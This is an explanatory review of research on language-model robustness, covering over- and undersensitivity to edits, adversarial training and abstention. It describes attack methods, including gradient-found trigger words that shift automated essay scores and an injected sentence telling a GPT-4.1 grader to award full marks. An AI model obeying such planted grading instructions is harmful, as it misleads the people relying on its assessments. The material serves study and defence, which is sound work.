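|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replace words with synonyms, often several at once | Replace a word with an antonym, or a name with another name |
| What must be true of the edit | The right answer stays the same | The right answer changes, or there no longer is one |
| What counts as success | The model changes its answer | The model keeps its answer (in some versions, with higher confidence) |
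| What can go wrong | The edit changes the meaning, so the new answer may be right | The edit doesn't affect the right answer, so the old answer may be right |

Either edit can also produce nonsense.

### Is it harder to show that meaning stayed the same?

It is usually easier to change an item's correct answer than to preserve it, as with the entity swaps against BERT. Chen and colleagues made it easier still by leaving out neutral inference items and pairs of questions that were not duplicates, because swapping in an antonym rarely changes those labels.

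Judges often disagree about whether an edit is harmless. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models checked control edits, which included synonym swaps. One accepted 88 to 97% of them and the other 44 to 72%. The second model often rejected a swap for making the text less fluent or changing something it should have preserved. Across all kinds of edit, the models' agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

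Inexact synonyms can inflate estimates of oversensitivity. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions that a language model had rewritten with synonyms. Average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points when the rewriting changed sentence structure instead. But in a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the synonym rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the theory's established name, so the edited question is harder even for a reader who knows the subject. Some of the 7.7-point drop may therefore reflect harder questions rather than oversensitivity.

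A human check, such as the clinicians' vote in *Sense and Sensitivity*, can reduce this problem. The paper also recalculated accuracy on the original wording using only the cases where the majority verdict had stayed the same. The clinicians' scores had appeared to improve after the rewording, but with this restriction they changed by at most 2.7 points.

### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose three models each answer 100 meaning-preserving pairs and 100 meaning-changing pairs, and get every original item right.

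| Model | Same answer on meaning-preserving pairs | Oversensitivity rate | Undersensitivity rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always changes its answer | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Usually responds correctly | 90 | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Researchers usually call the first column consistency. The model that never changes its answer scores perfectly on it but fails on every meaning-changing pair. The model that always changes its answer has the same average of the two rates, so a test has to report both.

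Training a model only for consistency can make it undersensitive. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one X-ray, the model clearly favoured "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but narrowly favoured "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" When they trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to say "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

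Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this. On 158 chest X-ray questions, the share of answers that changed under paraphrase fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy did not change significantly (84.2% to 82.3%). These figures still don't give the undersensitivity rate, because neither accuracy nor consistency was measured on pairs of questions with different right answers.

Several current measures have the same gap. XParaCon, from *RoParQ* (2025), is based on how much a model's accuracy varies between paraphrases of the same questions. A model that always chose option A would show no variation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example when ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Counting only questions that a model gets right in every wording fixes that problem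 and penalises the model that always chooses A, but it still doesn't test meaning-changing edits.

### Essay scorers with both faults

The same automated essay scorer can have high rates of both errors. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three scorers on school essays written for eight assignments. One used BERT, and the other two, SkipFlow and MANN, were older neural networks.

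To test over-stability, the researchers damaged the essays in several ways:

- Deleting words, least important first. The BERT scorer's agreement with human marks stayed within 95% of its original level after it lost a quarter of the words. For MANN, deleting 40% of the words changed scores by less than 1%.
- Shuffling the sentences. Scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for BERT, and about half of the scores that changed went up.
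- Adding a falsehood at the beginning. In one example, the scores out of 30 went from 24 to 25 for SkipFlow and from 21 to 22 for BERT, and stayed at 18 for MANN.

One test of oversensitivity was to search for a few words that would shift the score of almost any essay. The search started with "the" repeated and used gradients to find better replacements. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one assignment, by an average of half the marking scale. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of its scores on another.

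Singla and colleagues report that adding as few as three tokens could raise or lower the scores of about 99% of essays, though their abstract puts the figure for "a few words" at about 95%. In their detailed results, which vary by scorer and assignment, three-token additions meant to raise scores did so for 41 to 100% of essays, and those meant to lower scores did so for 14 to 81%. The 99% figure therefore doesn't describe a typical attack in one chosen direction.

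Two experts in language testing compared samples of the altered essays with the originals. They agreed that the damaged essays deserved lower scores, except for some in which words had been replaced with similar ones. For essays with the added tokens, they recommended lowering the score only slightly. The scorers therefore responded too little to serious damage and too much to a trivial addition.

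Singla and colleagues attribute both faults to the scorers' reliance on individual words regardless of context. If a few words determine the score, deleting or rearranging the others changes it little, but adding one of the influential words can change it a lot.

Newer scorers that use large language models have a related weakness. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 100 essays by adding a sentence that told the grader to award full marks. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. This is oversensitivity, because the essays had not improved. However, GPT-4.1 followed an instruction in the essay, whereas the older scorers responded to words associated with high or low marks in their training data.

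### What happened after training against synonyms

Chen and colleagues tested whether reducing oversensitivity (their "fickle" errors) increases undersensitivity (their "obstinate" ones). Both of their attacks rank an input's words by importance to the model, then try replacing them with words of the same part of speech, starting with the most important.

- For fickle examples, the replacements are the word's nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Their cosine similarity to the original word must be at least 0.8. The attack can replace any number of words, but the whole sentence must stay similar.
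- For obstinate examples, the replacement is an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The attack can replace only one word.

They then trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly swaps in synonyms during training without changing the label. They compared it with ordinary training, A2T (a standard form of adversarial training on synonym edits), and two versions of their own method, balanced adversarial training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on MNLI, so lower numbers are better.

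| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: antonyms | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| Balanced, triplet | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds, but antonym attacks became more successful, by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on unedited items hardly changed, so the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary test. Smaller training batches made the effect stronger, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model was overfitting to the synonym edits.

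They explain the rise by a mismatch between distance and meaning. Let x_f be a version of x with the same right answer and x_o a version with a different one. The problem arises when

dist(x, x_f) > dist(x, x_o)

An edit x_o that changes the meaning of an input x can be closer to x than a harmless paraphrase x_f. For example, using "sameness" in the question about analog and digital systems changes only one word, while a harmless paraphrase might change five. Training a model to ignore every edit up to the distance of x_f would then also train it to ignore x_o.

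Formal guarantees against synonym attacks can have the same flaw as the certificates against typing errors, in that they can cover edits that change the meaning. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, aims to certify that a model's answer stays the same for every combination of substitute words whose vectors are close to those of the original words.

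*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code, so the model can't tell them apart. In response to the concern that this erases real distinctions, the paper reports that accuracy fell by only 2.4% in a test with random substitutions. The small drop is reassuring about accuracy, but a test of undersensitivity would need edits that change the correct label.

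### Balanced adversarial training

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train on both kinds of edit. For each input x, the method makes one version with synonyms, x_f, and one with an antonym, x_o. It then pulls the model's internal representation of x_f towards that of x and pushes the representation of x_o away. If d is the distance between two representations, the pairwise version adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

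α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

The weights α and β set the importance of the two parts, and m is a margin, the distance that x_o should reach. The triplet version compares the two distances directly:

λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Suppose d(x, x_f) is 0.2, d(x, x_o) is 0.3, m is 1 and all the weights are 1. The pairwise penalty is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and the triplet penalty is 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9. The two are always equal when the weights are all 1, because Chen and colleagues set m to 1 and give the range of d as 0 to 1, so taking the maximum never changes the value in either formula. The formulas therefore differ only in their weights, which may be why the two penalties produce such similar results.

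The triplet version made BERT less vulnerable to both antonym and synonym attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Antonym attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time instead of 57.5%, and synonym attacks 25.7% instead of 36.6%. On the duplicate-question task, the success rate fell from 44.9% to 16.2% for antonym attacks and from 21.2% to 15.7% for synonym attacks.

The gain on antonyms may be narrower than it looks, because training and testing used antonyms from the same source. A model could learn to react to typical antonyms and still miss a changed name or date. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms change the meaning "most of the time" but give no rate, so some of the attacks that still succeed may be cases where the model was right to keep its answer.

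### Is the trade-off necessary?

In principle, curing one need not worsen the other. An edit either changes the right answer or leaves it the same, so a competent reader can avoid both errors. A conflict is unavoidable only if the synonym list contains words that change the meaning, because a model then has to be undersensitive to get a perfect score on the synonym test.

The experiments also suggest that the rise in undersensitivity depends on the training method and the data. On MNLI, A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks by 11 to 15 points and left that of antonym attacks about the same. On the duplicate-question task, it lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3% but raised it by about two points on RoBERTa. On SNLI, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 27.5% to 4.2%, while that of antonym attacks rose by only 2.2 points. When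 Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the duplicate-question task but no significant one on MNLI.

But no method in their comparison was best on both attacks. Balanced training left BERT more than twice as vulnerable to synonyms on MNLI as SAFER did (25.7% against 10.6%). These results don't show whether some compromise remains at high levels of robustness or whether a better method could remove it.

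In image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that defences against oversensitivity made models worse at noticing small changes that alter the right label.

A more recent method also trains against both errors. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's replies during its training. They trained a reward model to prefer the better of two replies that differed in a quality such as factual accuracy, and to treat pairs of replies to an unrelated question as ties. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and the model did better on a test with reworded inputs. The two aims were evidently compatible there, although these scores don't measure the two errors separately.

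### Prompt sensitivity in current models

Research on large language models mostly studies oversensitivity, under the name "prompt sensitivity". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made harmless edits, such as adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant phrases, to questions from eight benchmarks. They counted an edit as harmless if the expected answer stayed the same and the question kept the information needed to find it. In a sample of the edits, 99.8% met both conditions.

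On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level edit lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases did much less harm to most models, lowering accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and at most 1.2 for the open-weight models, but GPT-5 lost 5.7. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average loss on three damaging edits, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

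Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. If a model always gets one question right and gets another right in half of its wordings, the total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125, or two-thirds, comes from wording. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the two commercial models. Each model answered each version once, so these shares include some random variation. This measure can't detect undersensitivity either, since a model that always chose option A would have a wording share of zero.

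The evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive is mixed. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms reduced larger models' accuracy more on MMLU but less on SQuAD. The MMLU result is partly due to the smallest models scoring near or below chance, which left their accuracy little room to fall.

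Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity inside the model through the joint effects of groups of words, such as "green hand", where the two words together suggest a beginner. Most of the important effects changed substantially when the prompt's format changed, even if the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model processed two prompts the same way.

### Could one cause produce both errors?

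*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared the influence of a question with that of its template, the standard wording around it. The study combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and recorded the logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. The exceptions were two versions of GPT-2.

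If templates also have more influence on the choice between answers, a model could make both errors. This is an inference; Liu and Chu did not show it. In the invented example below, the model chooses A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

| Template | Question | Template's effect | Question's effect | Total | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | +3 | +1 | +4 | A | A |
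| 1 | altered | +3 | −1 | +2 | A | B |
| 2 | original | −3 | +1 | −2 | B | A |

The template affects the model's answer more than the question does, so the model is both undersensitive and oversensitive. It gives the same answer when the question is altered to require a different one, and it changes its answer when only the template changes, which shouldn't matter.

Some other results are consistent with this. The dialogue model VHRED changed its replies more after paraphrases than after negations, and the models in the LeetCode study tolerated missing words far better than obscure ones. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewording sometimes shifted a model's internal representations more than a change of meaning did. According to the paper, however, its edits mixed changes of content with changes of form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

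The main weakness of the inference is that logits can change without changing the answer. If one template gives options A and B logits of 5 and 3, and another gives them 9 and 7, both scores rise by 4 but A still leads by 2. Liu and Chu's models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most were several years old. A direct test would change the template and the meaning of the same questions separately, and count how often each change altered a current model's answer.

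## Why do models ignore changes that matter, and which training helps?

Researchers have offered several explanations for undersensitivity, and most of them suggest a remedy. For example, if a model ignores changes because it never learned to assign low confidence, training it to do so should help. A successful remedy supports the explanation behind it but doesn't prove it, because training on altered inputs may only teach a model to detect that kind of alteration.

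### Overconfidence on unfamiliar text

In ordinary training, every input makes sense and has a right answer, and the model's loss falls as it gives that answer a higher probability. Feng and colleagues argue that a model trained this way never learns to lower its confidence on nonsense. That would explain why DrQA remained so confident in "Stanford University" after "Broncos" was removed from the question.

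Input reduction gave similar results on copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data, so stopping training earlier would not have helped. Too much training was a possible cause because networks often become more confident late in training without becoming more accurate.

Feng and colleagues instead changed what the model learns. They ran input reduction on every training item, collected the shortest fragments, and fine-tuned the model to maximise

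Σ log P(y | x) + λ · Σ H(P(· | x̃))

The first sum is the usual objective, for normal inputs x with correct answers y. The second sum covers the fragments x̃. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

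| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fragment length before | Fragment length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 | 78.03 | 2.27 words | 4.97 words |
| SNLI | 85.71 | 85.72 | 1.50 words | 2.20 words |
| Visual question answering | 61.61 | 61.54 | 2.30 words | 2.87 words |

Before the new training, the question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to "did". Afterward it was reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence in its answer to the fragment fell from 0.91 to 0.52. People's F1 on the SQuAD fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6, compared with 80.6 on full questions. The fragments improved not only because they were longer, since people preferred them to random fragments of equal length 62.8% of the time, up from 53.7%. On SNLI the improvement was small. Human accuracy on entailment fragments rose from 27.7% to 32.4%, which is still no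 better than guessing.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on fragments made by random deletion. This neither lengthened the fragments left by input reduction nor improved accuracy. If the models were overconfident on all short, ungrammatical text, random fragments should have helped too. The problem seems to be that a model treats particular leftover words as enough to make its prediction.

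Longpre and colleagues found that different models tend to keep the same words from a question. They measured the overlap between two fragments of a question as roughly the number of words in both divided by the number in either. Fragments from two copies of a model trained with different random seeds overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for random fragments. Fragments from BERT and XLNet overlapped by 30%. Fragments from copies of BERT trained on different datasets overlapped by 29 to 41%, compared with 7 to 22% for random fragments.

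They took this as evidence against overconfidence. They also pointed out that pretraining hardly changed the length of the fragments (2.0 words for DrQA on SQuAD and 2.3 for BERT). Earlier studies had found that pretrained models' confidence matches their accuracy better, so their fragments should have been noticeably longer if overconfidence were the cause. The argument from length is weak because those studies covered other tasks. On most SQuAD fragments, BERT was even more confident than on the full question, so pretraining had not removed the supposed cause.

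Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained BERT with a similar entropy penalty on each of six datasets. The penalty worked as intended, with people giving exactly the right answer to 43.5% of the new SQuAD fragments, up from 32.0%. But average F1 fell by 0.2 points on the training dataset, 2.7 on other datasets and 0.6 on Jia and Liang's adversarial questions. Results varied a lot with the training data. On the adversarial questions, the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points, while the one trained on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, lost 4.0.

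Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't read. To support this, they gave models fragments produced by a model trained on a different dataset. The models performed about halfway between their levels on random fragments and on full questions. Overconfidence may therefore explain why a model is so certain about a fragment, but reducing it doesn't improve the model's reading comprehension. Neither study tested whether the penalty makes a model respond to edits that change meaning.

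### Shortcuts in the training data

A model may also ignore a word because it didn't need that word to answer the training questions. Welbl and colleagues tested this with data that Lewis and Fan built from SQuAD 1.1 in 2019. Each training passage contained only one person, date or number that could be the answer, so a model could answer every "when" question by returning the only date. The test passages contained several candidates. The table gives BERT-base's F1 scores.

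| Answer type | One candidate per training passage | The same, with altered questions added | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

For the control, Welbl and colleagues pooled all the passages and split them again, so the training and test passages were alike. The shortcut seems to lower the model's score by 15 to 33 points. The true drop is probably smaller, because the control's test set also contains easy passages with a single candidate.

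The middle column is better evidence. Each added question has a name or other entity swapped for a different one, so the correct label becomes "no answer". The passage still has only one date, but returning it is now wrong, so the shortcut no longer works. F1 rose by 3.5 to 10.9 points on ordinary questions about passages with several candidate answers. A model that had only learned to abstain more often would not have improved on these.

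Longpre and colleagues argue that shortcuts do not cause short fragments, because one dataset's flaws should not appear in another. But the shortcut of returning whatever fits the question word could work on any dataset where few passages contain a second candidate answer.

Welbl and colleagues used the same kind of training as a defence against their attack. If Ω is the normal training data and Ω′ the set of altered questions labelled "no answer", the loss is

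L = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

They filled Ω′ in two ways. Data augmentation draws entity swaps at random. Adversarial training searches for swaps that currently fool the model and repeats the search as the model changes. The table gives results for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 and BERT-base on NewsQA, with an attack that tries 256 replacements per step.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0: attack success | SQuAD 2.0: F1, answerable | SQuAD 2.0: F1, unanswerable | NewsQA: attack success | NewsQA: F1, answerable |
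|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 37.3% | 53.1 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 20.8% | 53.6 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 29.1% | 50.4 |

Augmentation left overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 unchanged at 76.5 because a loss of 4.9 points on answerable questions offset a gain of 4.7 on unanswerable ones. The augmented model abstains more readily. That alone would lower the attack's success rate, since a model that abstains has not repeated its old answer. Two other results suggest that the models learned more than to abstain more readily. Adversarial training nearly halved the success rate on SQuAD 2.0 with a loss of 0.7 points on answerable questions, and augmentation nearly halved it on NewsQA with no loss.

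Random swaps worked better than searched ones on both datasets. Welbl and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the attacks found during training.

The remaining vulnerability is also harder to find. With 32 replacements per step instead of 256, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of questions against the augmented model, compared with 44.0% against the standard one. Using 256 replacements raised the augmented model's rate fourfold, so a larger search might raise it further.

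### No penalty for repeating the old answer

Standard training pairs each input with its right answer but rarely includes a near-copy of the input for which that answer is wrong. Welbl and colleagues could add such near-copies because "no answer" was a suitable label for most of them. Dialogue has no such label. Niu and Bansal had a reference reply to each original support message but none to the negated version, and training a model to give the original reply to the negated message would have made it more undersensitive.

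They therefore penalised the old reply. If t is the reference reply, s the original message and a the altered one, the loss for each example is

−log P(t | s) + α · max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The first term is the usual loss. The second is a max-margin penalty, which disappears once log P(t | s) exceeds log P(t | a) by at least the margin M. Niu and Bansal set α to 1 and M to 0.1. If log P(t | s) is −20.00 and log P(t | a) is −20.02, the penalty is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. A margin of 0.1 requires the old reply to be only about 11% more probable after the original message than after the altered one. A model could meet this requirement and still assign the old reply the highest probability in both cases.

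It still had an effect. Across two models and two kinds of edit, all eight F1 scores against the old replies fell, seven of them significantly. The largest proportional drop was in Reranking-RL's entity F1 on negated messages, from 3.79 to 2.78. Scores on the original messages held steady or rose.

These scores show that the models moved away from the old replies, but not whether the new replies were suitable. The human evaluation doesn't settle this either, because it covered only unaltered messages. Judges preferred the standard VHRED to the version trained on negations in 41 of 100 cases, and the trained version in 34. They preferred the version trained on antonyms to the standard one by 40 to 31, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

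In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) added an "invalid" label for shuffled text to BERT-based models and trained them on equal numbers of normal and shuffled items. They shuffled a text by cutting it into pieces of one, two or three words and putting the pieces in random order. The trained models marked 94.5 to 99.5% of shuffled MNLI items as invalid, even when only the premise or only the hypothesis was shuffled. They also marked about 1.3% of normal items as invalid.

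Forced invalidation avoids the problem that shuffled sentences have no defined right answer. But a model can succeed just by recognising that a sentence is badly formed, without using word order to work out meaning.

Chaturvedi and colleagues applied the same idea to missing evidence. Their intervention-based training combines three versions of each CoQA item: the full story, the story cut off after the decisive evidence, and the cut-off story with that evidence deleted. The model learns to give the usual answer to the first two and "unknown" to the third. The table shows how often each model gave the original answer to new questions after this training, before and after the evidence was deleted.

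| Model | Evidence present, standard training | Evidence present, new training | Evidence deleted, standard training | Evidence deleted, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1% | 70.7% | 57.8% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3% | 76.7% | 55.7% | 5.0% |
| XLNet-large | 78.5% | 74.1% | 44.3% | 5.5% |

All three models answered "unknown" to 94 to 95% of the questions without evidence. The improvement was equally large on HotpotQA, which originally had no "unknown" answers. This strongly supports the view that the models had kept answering because they had not been trained to recognize when they shouldn't. The drawback was greatest for XLNet-large, which answered "unknown" to 10.7% of questions with the evidence present, up from 2.6%.

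The training also changed the models' internal representations. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared the vectors that RoBERTa-large uses to represent the whole input. Under standard training, the vectors for the full story and the story without the evidence had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so deleting the evidence changed the representation little. After the new training, the similarity was 0.47. Cutting irrelevant text from the end still had little effect, with a similarity of 0.95.

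### Signals that don't reach the answer

A different explanation is that the model detects the change but doesn't act on it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, a set of mathematics problems that lack necessary information or are otherwise faulty. One problem, for example, uses an operation "⊗" without defining it. The prompt told the models not to make assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

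An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning abstained on only 16.9% of the faulty problems. It gave a definite answer to 27.8%, often after inventing the missing detail, and was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the other 55.3%. Those unfinished cases are failures to abstain, but they aren't undersensitivity because the model gave no answer.

Liu and colleagues looked in two ways for signs that models recognize unsolvable problems. They interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it would have abstained at one or more of those points. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was mostly above 80% by the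 end, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results show that information about the flaw was available during the reasoning, but neither proves that the model had recognised it. An interrupted model had many chances to abstain and was counted as abstaining if it did so once. The probe may have detected traces of what the model had already written, such as repeated attempts to define "⊗".

If so, a system should be able to use it. Liu and colleagues ran the probe at the end of each stretch of reasoning. When it indicated an unsolvable problem, they inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was missing. They also made the model finish early. The table gives results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

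| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Solvable problems correct, before | Solvable problems correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

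Most of the effect came from the instruction. When the researchers made the Llama model finish early without the instruction, it abstained on 26.1% of the unsolvable problems, and its share of unsupported answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Cutting a model's reasoning short can therefore, on its own, make it guess more.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how much of the problem comes from models noticing that information is missing but failing to act on it. A language model read each reasoning trace and judged whether the tested model had noticed the gap. The researchers then trained two open models on problems with missing premises, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

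| Model | Abstained, before training | Abstained, after training | Noticed the problem, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

After training, Qwen3 still failed to abstain on 36.4% of the problems. Assuming it detected the flaw whenever it abstained, it missed the flaw on 22.2% of all problems and detected it but answered anyway on 14.2%. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's model missed the flaw on 35.3% and detected it but answered anyway on 12.0%. Missing the flaw was therefore probably the more common failure in both trained models, though answering despite detecting it was also a real problem.

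Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes a model state whether the question is answerable before it starts to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop. The training reward has parts for following the format, acting consistently with the verdict, and length. The main part scores the outcome:

| | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
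| Information missing | +1 | – | 0 |
| Information sufficient | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The −1 penalty discourages needless abstention. If a model estimates a probability p that information is missing, and would answer correctly with probability c when nothing is missing, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for abstaining and (1 − p)c for answering. For a problem the model could certainly solve (c = 1), abstaining has the higher expected reward only when p is above 2/3. If c is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6.

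With this training, the models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. This result is less impressive because the format forces a model to stop once it has written "unanswerable". The figure also excludes problems the models failed to notice.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking for the missing information, a lower one for answering under a stated assumption, and a still lower one for abstaining. It penalises assumptions that the question doesn't support.

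### Old values that win over new ones

The correct answer can also change in the middle of a conversation. If a user asks for gluten-free recipes and later switches to a Mediterranean diet, a model that still suggests gluten-free meals has ignored the update. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) studies this error. In its simplest test, the model reads a text in which the value of one variable changes several times, and then has to give the current value. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable. The model was almost perfect on equally long texts without updates, so the length of the text did not cause the errors.

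Stronger models fail only after more updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

The researchers trained a probe to identify the current value from the model's internal state as it answered. Even when the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With shuffled labels, the figure was 3 to 6%. The current value was still available inside the model, so forgetting doesn't explain the error.

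Attention seems to explain part of it. At each step, a transformer distributes weights over the earlier text that determine how much each position contributes. In Qwen, old values took a share of the attention 19.4 percentage points larger when the model was wrong than when it was right, after adjusting for length. A simplified one-layer model shows how this can happen. If the current value has an attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s₁ to s_k, the probability of copying the current value is

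P(current) = exp(s_c/T) / [exp(s_c/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_k/T)]

where T controls how sharply attention focuses on the highest score. Suppose T is 1 and the current value scores 1 point higher than each old one. With one old value, the probability is 73%. With four it is 40%, so the old values win more often than not, although each of them has less attention than the current value.

To test this cause directly, Guo and colleagues changed the scores without retraining the models. In selected parts of the network, they added β to the score of the current value and subtracted β from the scores of the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on an old one by e^(2β), or about 7.4 when β is 1. For comparison, they also added the current value to the prompt as a reminder.

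| Model | Correct, unchanged | Correct, attention shifted | Correct, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

In the first four models, β varied with the input, and the models kept at least 98% of their originally correct answers. Shifting attention to random positions, or in random parts of the network, helped less. This is good causal evidence that attention affects which value a model chooses. The last model used a fixed β, which corrected only 13 of its 491 old-value errors, so the result may not extend to every model.

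The method has limited practical use because a program must first identify the current value, and it could then simply report that value. The method also works by turning attention away from old values in the prompt, so it cannot target a memorised solution to a familiar problem that does not appear there.

Current models fail on a harder version. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots, and asked about the final state. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18, though the output limit cut off nine of Opus's attempts. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. These errors are weaker evidence that a model ignored an update, because it can also fail by losing track of a long chain of moves.

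### Does the training help with other edits?

Data augmentation and adversarial training also help protect models against swaps that use entities not seen in training. When Welbl and colleagues attacked with a new list of entities, they succeeded on 51.7% of questions with the standard model, 20.7% with data augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training. These rates are close to or below those for the original list, so the models had not just memorised which names to reject.

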